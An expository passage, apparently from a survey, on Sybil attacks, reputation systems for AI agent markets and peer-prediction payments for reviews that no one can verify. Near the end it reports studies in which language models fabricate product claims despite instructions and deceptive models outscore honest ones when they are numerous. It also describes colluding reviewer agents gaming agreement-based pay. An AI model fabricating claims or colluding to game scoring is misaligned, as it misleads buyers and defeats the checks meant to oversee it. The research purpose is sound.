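Dues and fees deal with an agent that uses one name after another. A party that holds many names at once can instead outnumber honest reporters. If ten honest buyers report that a seller's translations are bad and the seller's owner uses 90 other names to report that they are good, a count of reports gives the seller 90 per cent approval.

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) argues that without a central authority, no large network can rule out one party holding multiple identities. His model favors the defenders by assuming that every message from an honest party arrives, nobody can jam the network, and the cryptography works. But it excludes direct physical links, because a cable to a known machine would already identify that machine.

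An agent in this network can use a trusted agency, its own tests or other agents to learn that two names belong to different parties. If there is no agency, its own test has to be a task that two parties can complete and one can't, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one machine needs for one. The weakest honest agent must be able to pass, which limits how hard the puzzles can be. An attacker with a thousand times the weakest agent's computing power can therefore pass as a thousand agents. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same machine for each one and establish any number of names.

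Letting accepted names vouch for new ones makes false identities easier to create. Suppose an agent accepts any name that 50 accepted names vouch for. An attacker with enough resources to establish 50 names can then use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. Even an attacker with minimal resources can gain extra names if honest agents test names at different times. Among 10,000 honest agents, it can show a different name to each group of 50 in turn. Each group then vouches for the name it tested, so the attacker ends up with 200 names.

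Douceur concludes that a network without an authority needs all parties to have nearly equal resources, everyone to test all names at the same time, and each name to have more vouchers than there are faulty parties. He says himself that the proofs are almost trivial, so the argument depends on his judgement that no large network can meet these conditions. That judgement looks sound for AI agents, because their owners range from people with one laptop to companies with data centres, and anyone can rent a thousand machines for an hour.

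However, the argument is about what an attacker can do and doesn't address whether the attack is worth the expense. A strategic attacker won't create an identity that costs more than it brings in. Most later defences accept that Sybils will exist and try to make them unprofitable or harmless.

Douceur also warns that designers may rely on an authority without noticing it. Some systems identify a machine by its internet address, which works only because bodies such as ICANN control how addresses are handed out. Others use a key the manufacturer built into the hardware. Either method may stop Sybil attacks, but the network then depends on an outside party, even if its designers call it decentralised.

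### EigenTrust and its small oracle

A market that can't limit the number of names can try to give more weight to the opinions of agents that have themselves earned trust. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes such a method for file-sharing networks, where some participants offered corrupted files.

Each agent *i* subtracts its bad experiences with agent *j* from its good ones, and treats a negative result as zero. It then divides by the total over all agents, so that its trust in others adds up to 1. Call the result *c*ᵢⱼ. The overall score *t*ⱼ of agent *j* is the sum of these opinions, weighted by the scores of the agents that hold them:

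*t*ⱼ = *c*₁ⱼ*t*₁ + *c*₂ⱼ*t*₂ + … + *c*ₙⱼ*t*ₙ.

The scores depend on each other, so the algorithm starts with equal scores and recalculates until they settle. The result is the same as if a visitor walked from agent to agent, choosing each next agent according to how much the current one trusts it. An agent's score is the share of time the visitor spends with it.

In a network of four agents, A trusts only B. B places 0.9 of its trust in A and 0.1 in X, which once helped it. X and Y have the same owner and trust only each other. A visitor who moves between agents at random, in proportion to their trust, will eventually step from B to X and then never leave the pair. X and Y therefore end up with all the trust in the network, although B's opinion of X was the only honest one in their favour.

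EigenTrust prevents this with pre-trusted peers, a few participants that the designers already believe to be honest. At each step the visitor has a probability *a* of jumping back to one of them. The formula becomes

*t*ⱼ = (1 − *a*)(*c*₁ⱼ*t*₁ + … + *c*ₙⱼ*t*ₙ) + *ap*ⱼ,

where *p*ⱼ is agent *j*'s share of the jumps, and is zero for everyone who isn't pre-trusted. The table gives the scores for *a* = 0.2.

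| Agent | No pre-trusted peer | A is pre-trusted | X is pre-trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
| X and Y together | 1 | 0.15 | 1 |

The honest agents behave the same way in all three columns, and only the choice of pre-trusted peer differs. Kamvar and colleagues call these peers "essential to this algorithm" and say that none of them may belong to a group of colluding cheats. The researchers suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers. The pre-trusted peers are a small oracle because everyone has to trust them, even though they don't have to judge every participant, and the algorithm can't verify that this trust is justified.

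In their simulations, the method greatly reduced bad downloads even when up to 70 per cent of the peers colluded. This supports the method in networks where the founders are honest. The method also assumes that peers which supply good files usually give honest opinions, but a patient cheat can supply good files to have its opinions believed.

EigenTrust's method for doing without a central computer is likewise only as reliable as whatever keeps names scarce. The network applies a fixed formula to each agent's identifier, such as its internet address, to choose several peers that calculate the agent's score. A majority vote settles any disagreement among them, but one party may hold most of the voting names.

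### Trust that starts from the asker

In the example, Y exists only to praise X. If Y didn't exist and X trusted nobody, the algorithm would count X's trust as going to A, and X would score 0.03. Adding Y raises X's score to 0.08, so X overtakes any honest agent with a score in between.

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that this weakness extends beyond EigenTrust to all symmetric reputation functions. Traupman describes a symmetric function as one in which reputations depend only on the pattern of links, not on how the agents are labeled. Loiseau (2016) states in the lecture slides *Network Economics* that, under this theorem, no symmetric function can prevent agents from improving their rank with Sybils, even if each attacker may add only one extra name.

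An attacker with unlimited names can build a complete copy of the market, with a false counterpart for every real agent and deal. A symmetric function ignores names, so it must give the copy of the best seller the same score as the real one.

A reputation function can avoid the theorem's result only if it treats some agents as special. EigenTrust with pre-trusted peers does this, but the example shows that its scores can still be manipulated. The alternative is to compute scores starting from the agent that asks for them. A buyer knows which of its own deals went well, and an attacker can't forge that knowledge. Suppose each link in the table shows how much one agent would risk on another, based on their past deals.

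| From | To | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | P | 10 |
| Buyer | Q | 6 |
| P | Seller S | 5 |
| Q | Seller S | 4 |
| Q | Seller X | 3 |
| X | Each of its 100 Sybils, and back | 1,000 |

The maximum flow from the buyer to a seller is the largest amount that could pass along these links if each were a pipe with the capacity shown. S can receive 5 through P and 4 through Q, a total of 9. X can receive only 3, because all flow to it must pass through the link from Q. X's Sybils can endorse it and each other for any amount, but they all lie behind the same link, so none of them scores above 3 either. If the buyer had counted endorsements instead, X would have had 101 and S only 2.

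Loiseau's slides add that under maximum flow, an agent can't raise its own score but can still improve its rank. Suppose a rival R receives 3 through X and 1 through P, for a total of 4. X can't raise its own score above 3, but it can withdraw its endorsement of R, which then falls to 1, below X. PathRank, which ranks agents by their shortest path from the asker, prevents both kinds of manipulation. Any agent whose shortest path runs through X is farther away than X and already ranks below it, so X gains nothing by interfering with that path.

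Personal scores don't help a buyer with no past deals, who has no links and so sees every seller score zero. Two buyers can also reach different scores for the same seller without either being mistaken, so the market no longer has one agreed record. Cooperation among agents that punish on each other's behalf often broke down when they disagreed in this way. Personal scores are therefore better suited to choosing a partner than to organising collective punishment. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* treats disagreement as normal and offers a protocol that limits the damage from each malicious user. The protocol's guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, including groups with incompatible tastes.

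### The ERC-8004 registries

Agents now have a public reputation system with free entry, so we can see how much of this happens in practice. The system, ERC-8004, is a standard for agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains (public ledgers). It went live on Ethereum in January 2026 and has three registries.

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token that points to a file describing its services. The owner can sell the token, so a new owner can take over both the name and its record. The reputation registry stores clients' scores, with tags for what each score measures. An agent's owner and authorised operators can't rate it from their own addresses, but the owner can still rate it from a new address they secretly control. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, and had no confirmed deployment on the main networks by mid-May 2026.

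The Ethereum standard acknowledges that Sybil attacks remain possible and can inflate the reputation of fake agents. Other developers are expected to build services for judging the reviewers. The registry itself publishes the reviews in a common format.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined every identity and review on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
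|---|---|---|---|
| Registered identities | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Identities with a valid file listing a service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as probable Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a review that moves the score | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 12,000 of roughly 173,000 identities listed a service that another agent could try to contact. The study describes these services as both "live" and "declared", so the number that actually worked may be lower. Many of the other identities were placeholders. On Ethereum, 446 batch transactions created almost half of all identities, and the top 1 per cent of wallets owned 58.5 per cent of them.

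The cost figures are the median fees for posting one review with the highest possible score. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) explains that one such review was enough to lift the median rated agent above a score of 90, which the study took as a sign of trust. Most scores were based on so few reviews that a single new one could change them, and posting one on Base cost about a quarter of a cent.

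The evidence of actual manipulation is less direct. Zhang and colleagues say the study flagged reviewers whose wallets received their first money from a shared source. A company or an exchange may fund many wallets for honest reasons, so some flagged reviewers may be independent. Still, more than 98 per cent of reviews on the three chains had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. A buyer has little reason to rely on such reviews even if no Sybil wrote them. The scores also measured different things, such as uptime and success rate, so their average meant little.

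### Ratings from payments

A payment is better evidence than a review if it goes to somebody the attacker doesn't control. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to build a rating system from payments that agents had already made. The researchers did the work at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar that agents use for most of these payments. Their data cover 66 million payments made between March and August 2026 through x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web request. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

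Anduin rates a provider the buyer has never used by looking for three-link chains in which the buyer has paid a known provider, another customer has paid that same provider, and that customer has also paid the new one. The amount paid across each link sets its capacity, and in the strictest version the rating is the maximum flow from the buyer to the new provider.

Suppose the buyer has paid $10 to provider P, and another customer has paid $5 to P and $5 to S, an honest newcomer. S gets a rating of 5. An attacker that wants the same rating for its own identity X can have a Sybil pay X any amount and lose only the network fee, because the money stays with the attacker. But X's rating can't exceed what the Sybil has paid P, so the attacker must pay P $5.

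Simpler rankings let the attacker avoid this expense. If the market counts a provider's customers, the attacker can create customers that pay one another. If it counts only customers that share a provider with the buyer, each Sybil needs to make just one tiny payment to P. If it adds up what those customers spend at X, a single Sybil can make one tiny payment to P and a large one to its owner.

Ramji and colleagues tested their methods on 813 buyers with simulated attackers. Manipulating the most accurate version's rating cost the equivalent of 20 per cent of the targeted buyers' total spending, compared with 0.9 per cent for collaborative filtering, the usual "customers like you also bought" method. The most accurate version also ranked the buyer's actual next provider first for 23.6 per cent of buyers, compared with 3.7 per cent for a plain ranking by usage.

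The average buyer in the full dataset spent only about $37 over the five months, and 20 per cent of that is about $7.50, though the 813 buyers in the test may have spent more. The attacker may also lose less than it pays, since it receives real services from P and may have a use for them. One large payment to a popular provider makes a Sybil a fellow customer of everyone who uses that provider. Ramji and colleagues define the attack cost for one buyer at a time, so attacking many buyers at once may cost less per buyer.

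The guarantee holds only if the attacker controls none of the providers that the buyer already pays. An attacker can break it by selling the buyer one cheap, honest service. Its Sybils can then pay this service as much as they like, get the money back, and recommend the attacker's other services, losing only the fees. The buyer's first purchases therefore matter a great deal, but Anduin has no payments from which to judge them. Payments also show only which providers customers return to or spend more with, so they won't reveal a bad translation that customers can't recognise.

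### A limit on what honest agents can lose

A personal score doesn't by itself limit the buyer's losses. In the small graph, X and each of its 100 Sybils score 3, so a buyer that treats each score as a separate allowance could risk 303 on one attacker.

AgentValve closes this gap by making payments use up capacity. When a buyer wants to pay a seller, the system looks for routes through the trust network with enough free capacity and reserves that capacity until the buyer reports on the result. A good report frees the capacity for later payments, and a bad one uses it up permanently. Every payment to X or its Sybils needs the link from Q to X, so the buyer can never have more than 3 at risk across all of them.

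Zhang and colleagues prove in general that the total honest agents have at risk with an attacker can't exceed the combined capacity of the links from honest agents to the attacker's side of the network. In their example, two honest agents each extend a link of 10 to an attacker, so the limit is 20, even though the attacker's four Sybils trust each other for 1,000. In tests with up to 10,000 Sybils, losses stayed within the limit.

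A bad report now does lasting damage to the links along the route, so a malicious buyer can cause harm by purchasing good services through honest intermediaries and falsely reporting that the services were bad. Zhang and colleagues limit this by letting a buyer gain capacity towards honest agents only after it has paid an honest seller and reported favourably on the result. They also limit the length of routes. If a route can have at most four links, each dollar attackers pay to honest sellers can destroy at most three dollars of capacity between honest agents.

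AgentValve's network starts from a set of agents called TrustRoots, which supply its initial capacity and which everyone must assume to be honest, like EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers. A new provider pays a TrustRoot a fee for its first incoming link. Checking and recording a typical payment costs between $0.04 and $0.21, which is 4 to 21 times the median payment in Anduin's data. The system therefore makes sense for larger purchases, where a buyer has more to lose.

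The limit is only the sum of the risks that honest agents have agreed to accept. If X has served Q well for months to earn a large link, the limit includes that link, and X can take its full value at once.

### When a good name tempts its owner

A seller with a better reputation gets more and larger jobs, so it has more to lose by cheating but also more of other people's money that it could take. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models both effects. An agent's reputation consists of its score and the length of its record, both of which attract business. The length matters because a high score means less after three jobs than after three hundred. At each point the agent either works honestly and chooses how much effort to put into quality, or takes part of the value customers have entrusted to it and starts again from a poor position.

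In the translation game, whether cheating is worthwhile depends on how quickly a seller can return to large jobs under a new name. Let δ be 0.9, and let a seller with an established name get jobs of size *v*. As before, it gains *v* by delivering a job and 2*v* by cheating on it. After cheating, it takes a new name, gets jobs of size 1 for a while, and then returns to size *v*. The table gives its expected total gain if the new name is free and the seller never cheats again.

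| Job size with an established name | Stays honest | Cheats, one round to rebuild | Cheats, two rounds to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 21.1 | 20.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 101.9 | 94.6 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,010.9 | 930.7 |

If the seller can rebuild its reputation in one round, cheating is always profitable, and more so as its reputation improves. If rebuilding takes two rounds, a seller with small jobs still gains by cheating, but one with large jobs stays honest, and its incentive to stay honest grows with its reputation. A long record can therefore be a reason to distrust a seller or to trust it, depending on how quickly the market trusts a new name.

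Sybil attacks and whitewashing reinforce each other. A new name may be expected to take months to earn its reviews, but an owner that can buy favourable reviews for less than a cent can skip most of that time. The owner can also build up the next name's reputation while still trading under the current one. A fixed entry fee becomes less effective as reputations grow, because the gain from a betrayal grows with the size of the jobs while the fee stays the same.

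A buyer can respond by keeping each job below the value of the seller's future business, but that value is now harder to estimate because it includes only the earnings the seller couldn't recover under a new name. Gatta and colleagues also consider deposits that an agent forfeits if it cheats. These make cheating less attractive, but they also raise honest agents' expenses and can change how much effort those agents put into their work.

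### Agents with accountable owners

The opposite approach is to make names scarce by tying every agent to a traceable person or firm. An owner whose agent cheated would then face exclusion, lawsuits or a lasting loss of business, even if the agent's name changed. Records would belong to the owner, so a company that runs a thousand agents could not let one cheat without damaging the reputation of the rest. Replacing the model behind an agent would not erase its record either.

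This brings back the authority that Douceur thought necessary. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* calls trusted certification the most common answer to Sybil attacks, and the only one that could eliminate them completely. It also points out that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each party receives only one certificate. In practice somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is expensive and slow in a large system. The authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities. If certificates go to firms, an owner can get another one cheaply wherever registering a new company is cheap.

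Names that can be traced to their owners also reduce privacy. Friedman and Resnick give the example of online support groups for people with AIDS, which could hardly exist if members had to reveal who they were. Whistle-blowers and dissidents have similar reasons to keep their activities separate. If a firm's agents made every purchase under a permanent public name, competitors could track the firm's plans. Traceable names also make participation less open, because an issuer that can certify owners can also refuse them, and people without the right documents can't take part.

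Friedman and Resnick propose a compromise in which people have permanent names that don't reveal who they are. An intermediary certifies only one pseudonym per person in each market. It uses a blind signature, which lets it sign the pseudonym without seeing it. Friedman and Resnick compare this to signing an unread letter through a sealed envelope that contains carbon paper. Agents refuse to cooperate with any name that lacks the signature. A cheat therefore can't get a new signed name in the same market, but its behaviour there isn't linked to its names in other markets. The intermediary may still guess who owns a new name if it appears just after a request, so owners can wait for a random time before using it.

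In *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, Makridis (2026) makes a related proposal for online communities, where people can now easily evade bans and abandon damaged reputations. In the model, conduct can improve when identities are harder to discard.

With one-time pseudonyms, the oracle only has to check whether an owner has already received a name for this market. That is much less than judging every deal, but everyone must still trust the result. An intermediary that secretly sold second names would let its customers whitewash again, and the blind signatures would make the fraud hard to trace.

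Even a reliable certificate doesn't show how good a translation is. Ramji and colleagues make this objection to identity credentials in general, which identify a provider without showing the quality of its service. A market with fixed names could hold reviewers responsible for false reports, but only if it had some way to find out which reports were false.

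## Judging honesty when no one can check the truth

A market could look for false reports by sending each job to two reviewing agents and comparing their verdicts. Suppose the job is a German translation, and nobody the market trusts reads German. The seller can't attach a proof that the work is correct, as it could if the job were a computation. The reviewers have no stake in the seller's business, but inspecting a translation takes effort, so the market must decide how to pay for verdicts it can't verify. One way is peer prediction, which pays agents for their reports based on how those reports compare with other agents' reports.

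### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest rule, output agreement, pays each reviewer 1 if the two verdicts match and nothing if they don't. Suppose 90 per cent of translations are good, each reviewer is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent.

A reviewer now finds a translation bad. Good translations that look bad make up 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 per cent of all jobs, and bad ones that look bad make up 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 per cent. So this translation is probably good after all, with probability 0.18/0.26 ≈ 0.69. The probability that an honest second reviewer says "good" is

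0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.2 ≈ 0.62.

The reviewer therefore expects to earn 0.38 by telling the truth and 0.62 by lying, so it says "good". If both reviewers reason this way, they say "good" every time and earn 1 per job without opening the file. Honest reviewers would match on only 68 per cent of jobs.

Under this rule, a reviewer with accuracy *p* does best by telling the truth only if the share of good work is between 1 − *p* and *p*. Here that range is 20 to 80 per cent. The rule therefore fails in markets where more than 80 per cent of the work is good, and buyers there never receive a warning about the occasional bad job.

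### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) corrects this by using several jobs. In the simplest version, a reviewer earns 1 if its verdict on a shared job matches the other reviewer's. It loses 1 if its verdict on a second job matches the other reviewer's verdict on an unrelated third job. Verdicts on unrelated jobs match only by chance, so the deduction removes what reviewers could earn without looking at the work.

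Each verdict counts once towards a reward and once towards a deduction. An honest reviewer says "good" on 74 per cent of all jobs and "bad" on 26 per cent. A reviewer that has found a translation bad therefore faces these odds:

| Its report | Chance of a match on the same job | Chance of a match on an unrelated job | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad" (the truth) | 0.385 | 0.26 | +0.125 |
| "Good" (the lie) | 0.615 | 0.74 | −0.125 |

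Honest reviewers earn about 0.065 per job on average. Reviewers that always say "good" earn 1 − 1 = 0, and reviewers that toss a coin also average 0. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher payoff, as long as reviewers are right more often than not and can't distinguish between jobs before inspecting them.

The reward for honesty is small compared with the bets. If inspecting a translation costs a reviewer 0.5, the market must multiply all payments by about 7.7 to cover this, and an honest reviewer can then lose 7.7 through bad luck on a single job. If 99 per cent of translations were good, the multiplier would be about 70.

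Laziness also remains an equilibrium. When every other reviewer always says "good", an honest one also earns 0, so it has no reason to do the work. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that a few trusted reviewers can break this equilibrium, even if the market doesn't know which ones they are. These reviewers are a small oracle, like EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers. If inspection takes effort, the payments have to grow as the trusted share shrinks. With a trusted reviewer in only one comparison in a hundred, the multiplier rises from 7.7 to about 770.

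### What each method needs to know

The original method needs only one job and two reviewers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, treat each report as a forecast of the other reviewer's report. With the numbers above, "bad" implies a probability of 0.62 that the other reviewer says "good", and "good" implies 0.78. The market pays each reviewer for the accuracy of its implied forecast, using a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters do best by stating what they believe. One such rule pays 1 minus the square of the error. Under this rule, a reviewer that found the translation bad expects 0.763 if it reports "bad" and 0.735 if it reports "good". According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), this was the first mechanism to make truth-telling a strict equilibrium without verification.

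Calculating the market's forecasts requires knowing how common good work is and how accurate reviewers are. Suppose the calculation treats 90 per cent of translations as good when only half are. A reviewer that finds a translation good expects the other reviewer to say "good" with probability 0.68. The market's forecast is 0.78 if the first reviewer says "good" and 0.62 if it says "bad". Because 0.62 is closer to 0.68, the first reviewer does better by saying "bad".

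Even with the right figures, two reviewers that always say "good" earn 0.953 a job under this rule, while honest ones average 0.813. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a more general proof by Jurca and Faltings. With two reviewers, one job and two possible verdicts, any scheme that makes honest verdicts an equilibrium also has a higher-paying equilibrium that reveals nothing.

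*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways to reduce the information the market needs: asking the agents directly, or comparing their reports over many jobs. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, takes the direct approach by having each respondent give an answer and predict how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the respondents collectively predicted, so people who believe they are in the minority can still expect to gain by telling the truth.

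Suppose many reviewers judge the same translation and predict what share of them will call it bad. If it is bad, 80 per cent call it bad, but the average prediction is 34 per cent. If it is good, 20 per cent call it bad, and the average prediction is 24 per cent. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the share of reviewers who gave it to the predicted share. A reviewer that found the translation bad expects a score of 0.13 for saying so and −0.31 for saying "good".

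No one running the market needs to know how common good work is, but the reviewers must share the same initial beliefs about it. Dasgupta and Ghosh object that the guarantee also requires an ever larger number of reviewers for each job, which is a lot of work when each must inspect it. They note that a later version works with few reviewers but again gives blind agreement the highest possible reward.

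Reviews often use more than two grades, and subtracting chance agreement isn't always enough then. Suppose two honest reviewers grade translations as follows, where each figure is a share of all jobs.

| First reviewer's grade | Second says bad | Second says fair | Second says good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 10% | 8% | 2% |
| Fair | 8% | 12% | 10% |
| Good | 2% | 10% | 38% |

The first reviewer says "bad" and the second says "fair" on 8 per cent of jobs, compared with the 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 per cent expected by chance. The reviewers can profit from this by saying "bad" whenever they see bad or fair work. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, this raises their pay from 0.22 to 0.26 a job, but the buyer can no longer tell fair translations from bad ones.

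Shnayder and colleagues' correlated agreement counts two grades as a match whenever they occur together more often than they would by chance. "Bad" and "fair" then match, so honest reviewers already earn 0.26. Merging the two grades doesn't change what they earn, because the method treats both grades identically. The method guarantees that no strategy earns more than honest reporting and that reporting without looking earns strictly less.

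The condition that simple chance correction needs often fails in practice. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses gave each other's work. The condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none with more. Correlated agreement made honest grading strictly better than merging grades on roughly half of the questions.

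| Method | What each reviewer reports | What the market must know | Reviewers and jobs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | A verdict | How common good work is and how accurate reviewers are | Two reviewers, one job |
| Bayesian truth serum | A verdict and a prediction of others' verdicts | Nothing, if reviewers share the same initial beliefs | Many reviewers, one job |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | "Good" or "bad" on several jobs | That reviewers are right more often than not | Two reviewers, three jobs |
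| Correlated agreement | A grade on several jobs | Which grades tend to occur together | Two reviewers, three jobs |

With enough jobs, the market can also estimate from the reports themselves which grades occur together. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) adapts the method to systems in which separate parties train one model together.

### Collusion and shared mistakes

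Peer prediction rewards anything that two reviewers' reports have in common, whether or not it concerns the quality of the work. Suppose both reviewers agree to say "good" whenever the file's first word has an even number of letters, which is true of half of all files. They always match on the shared job and match half the time on unrelated ones, so under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule they earn 0.5 per job, nearly eight times what honest reviewers earn. Dasgupta and Ghosh rule out collusion by assuming that reviewers don't know whom the market will compare them with. That assumption offers little protection if one owner runs many of the reviewing agents.

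Reviewers could also swap the labels, calling every good translation "bad" and every bad one "good", and earn exactly as much as honest reviewers. Shnayder and colleagues think this unlikely, because reviewers would have to coordinate and would earn nothing extra. A few honest reviewers would also make swapping unprofitable for anyone whose reports are compared with theirs.

Reviewers can make the same mistakes without colluding. Shnayder and colleagues point out that students could grade an essay by its length, which takes less effort than reading it and may make their grades agree more. Similarly, two agents built on the same language model may both rate a translation highly because its German is fluent, and miss the same mistranslated warning.

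In the extreme case, two reviewers built on the same model are each right 80 per cent of the time but always make the same errors. They match on every shared job and earn 1 − 0.615 = 0.385, about six times the pay of reviewers with independent errors. But the buyer learns less from them, because the second verdict adds nothing to the first. When both say "bad", the probability that the translation is bad is 0.31, compared with 0.64 for two reviewers with independent errors.

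The payments even encourage reviewers to run the same model. An honest reviewer on a different model earns 0.065 when the market compares it with one of these copies, and can raise this to 0.385 by switching to their model. To get independent verdicts, the market would have to require different models and have some way to verify which model each reviewer runs.

Another remedy, which Shnayder and colleagues credit to Gao and others, is to check a random fraction of reports against the truth. This requires an oracle, but only for some of the jobs. If every correct report earned the same reward, a reviewer would do better by always saying "good", which is right 90 per cent of the time, than by reporting honestly, which is right only 80 per cent of the time. To make it worthwhile for a reviewer to report bad work, the market would have to reward a correct "bad" more than 2.25 times as much as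 a correct "good".

### Peer prediction with language models

Written reviews rarely match word for word, but a language model can estimate how much one helps to predict another. Qiu, Carroll and Allen use this to score answers in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026). A model called the expert estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. The expert doesn't need to know the correct answer.

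The researchers used 37,079 questions from 85 fields. In one experiment, they lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by training it on deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model used in the scoring had only 0.135 billion parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly recovered less.

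Qiu and colleagues also compared copies of the same model prompted to be honest or deceptive. The scores separated the two groups better when the expert was much weaker than the participants. They explain that a weak expert can't solve the problem itself, so it depends more on the answer it sees, which makes an honest answer more helpful and a deceptive one more damaging. By contrast, models that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. The advantage of weak experts also appeared when the participants came from different model families, so it doesn't depend on honest copies of one model sounding alike.

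The scores were less reliable as a measure of correctness. Their correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. Using a larger expert could make the scores less reliable. On individual questions, their correlation with correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, it was 0.24.

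Deceptive participants could also outnumber honest ones. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored below the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored above them. With a much smaller expert, honest participants still scored higher when there were two deceivers, but results were mixed with three. The paper's theory covers only participants that deceive independently, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem. Most of the deceivers were also following a prompt rather than choosing answers to earn a high score, so the experiments provide little evidence about what paid reviewing agents would do.

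### Oracles that vote

Blockchain systems have paid people real money for reports that agree, as a way to supply their programs with facts from outside the chain. In 2014, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed SchellingCoin, in which participants report a fact such as a price, and those whose reports are close to the median earn a reward. The name refers to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that people who can't communicate often coordinate on the most obvious answer, and Buterin expected that answer to be the truth.

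Several later systems use the same idea. In Augur, token holders report the outcomes of bets. Kleros draws jurors at random, in proportion to the tokens they have deposited, and rewards those who vote with the majority. In UMA, anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, and token holders vote only if somebody disputes it. Because votes depend on tokens, creating fake identities (Sybils) doesn't help an attacker, but large holders get more votes.

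These systems don't subtract chance agreement, but voting only on disputed cases partly makes up for this. If 90 per cent of all translations are good but only half of the disputed ones are, a voter that finds a disputed translation bad expects another honest voter to agree with probability 0.68, so it does better by voting honestly.

Bribery is a more serious problem. In 2015, Buterin described an attack that may cost the briber nothing. Suppose 100 voters must decide whether a translation is good, and each earns 1 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The translation is bad, but the seller promises 1.1 to anyone who votes "good" and ends up in the minority.

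| A voter's choice | Payoff if the majority says "bad" | Payoff if the majority says "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Vote "bad" | 1 | 0 |
| Vote "good" | 1.1 | 1 |

Voting "good" now pays more whatever the others do. If everyone votes "good", it wins, nobody is in the minority and the seller owes nothing. The voters have to believe the promise, so the seller might lock the money in a program that pays automatically. Locking up about 54 is enough because at most 49 voters can be in the minority, and the seller gets the money back if the attack works.

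Larger rewards or penalties for voters and appeals to larger juries increase the sum the seller must lock up. Voters may also refuse the bribe to protect the value of their tokens, which would fall if people stopped trusting the oracle. As a last resort, Augur can split into rival versions, and users can abandon the one that accepted a false answer. These last two defences work only if people outside the vote can recognise the truth, which is plausible for an election result but not for one buyer's translation.

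A dispute in March 2025 shows how such a vote can go wrong. Traders on Polymarket, a prediction market that relies on UMA to settle its bets, had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. Proposing an answer took a bond of only $750. CoinDesk (2025) reported that the market's probability of "yes" rose from 9 to 100 per cent between 24 and 25 March, and that the bet paid out as "yes" although there was no official agreement.

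ForkLog (2025) reported an allegation that one large holder had manipulated the result by casting 5 million tokens, about a quarter of all votes, through three accounts. Digital Money Box's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* quotes a Polymarket user who denied this. The user said that the voters were the same large holders who vote in every dispute and don't bet on Polymarket, and that they had ignored a clarification of the bet's terms to collect their rewards and avoid penalties. Polymarket refused to issue refunds.

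A quarter of the votes isn't a majority, so even if the allegation is true, many other holders must have voted the same way. If the user is right, the voters chose the false result because the system paid them to agree with each other, and no bribe or conspiracy was needed.

### Using buyers' complaints

A marketplace can also learn from buyers who discover that a seller misled them. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which language models wrote product listings based on real catalogues. The models had information on only some of each product's true attributes and could add claims of their own. Under competitive pressure, 63 to 80 per cent of the claims they added were false, even though they were instructed to list only genuine attributes.

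Rewording the instructions helped only in some cases. The most effective version warned that false claims would lead to complaints and a penalty. In one setting, it reduced the share of added claims that were fabricated to 48 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini and 43 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the share was still 81 per cent for Gemma 3 and 72 per cent for Llama 3.3.

The researchers' remedy, CARP, lowers a seller's reputation according to the complaints against it. The platform sees the seller's reputation *r*, between 0 and 1, and its complaint rate *D*. The penalty in each round is

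*P* = *c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ),

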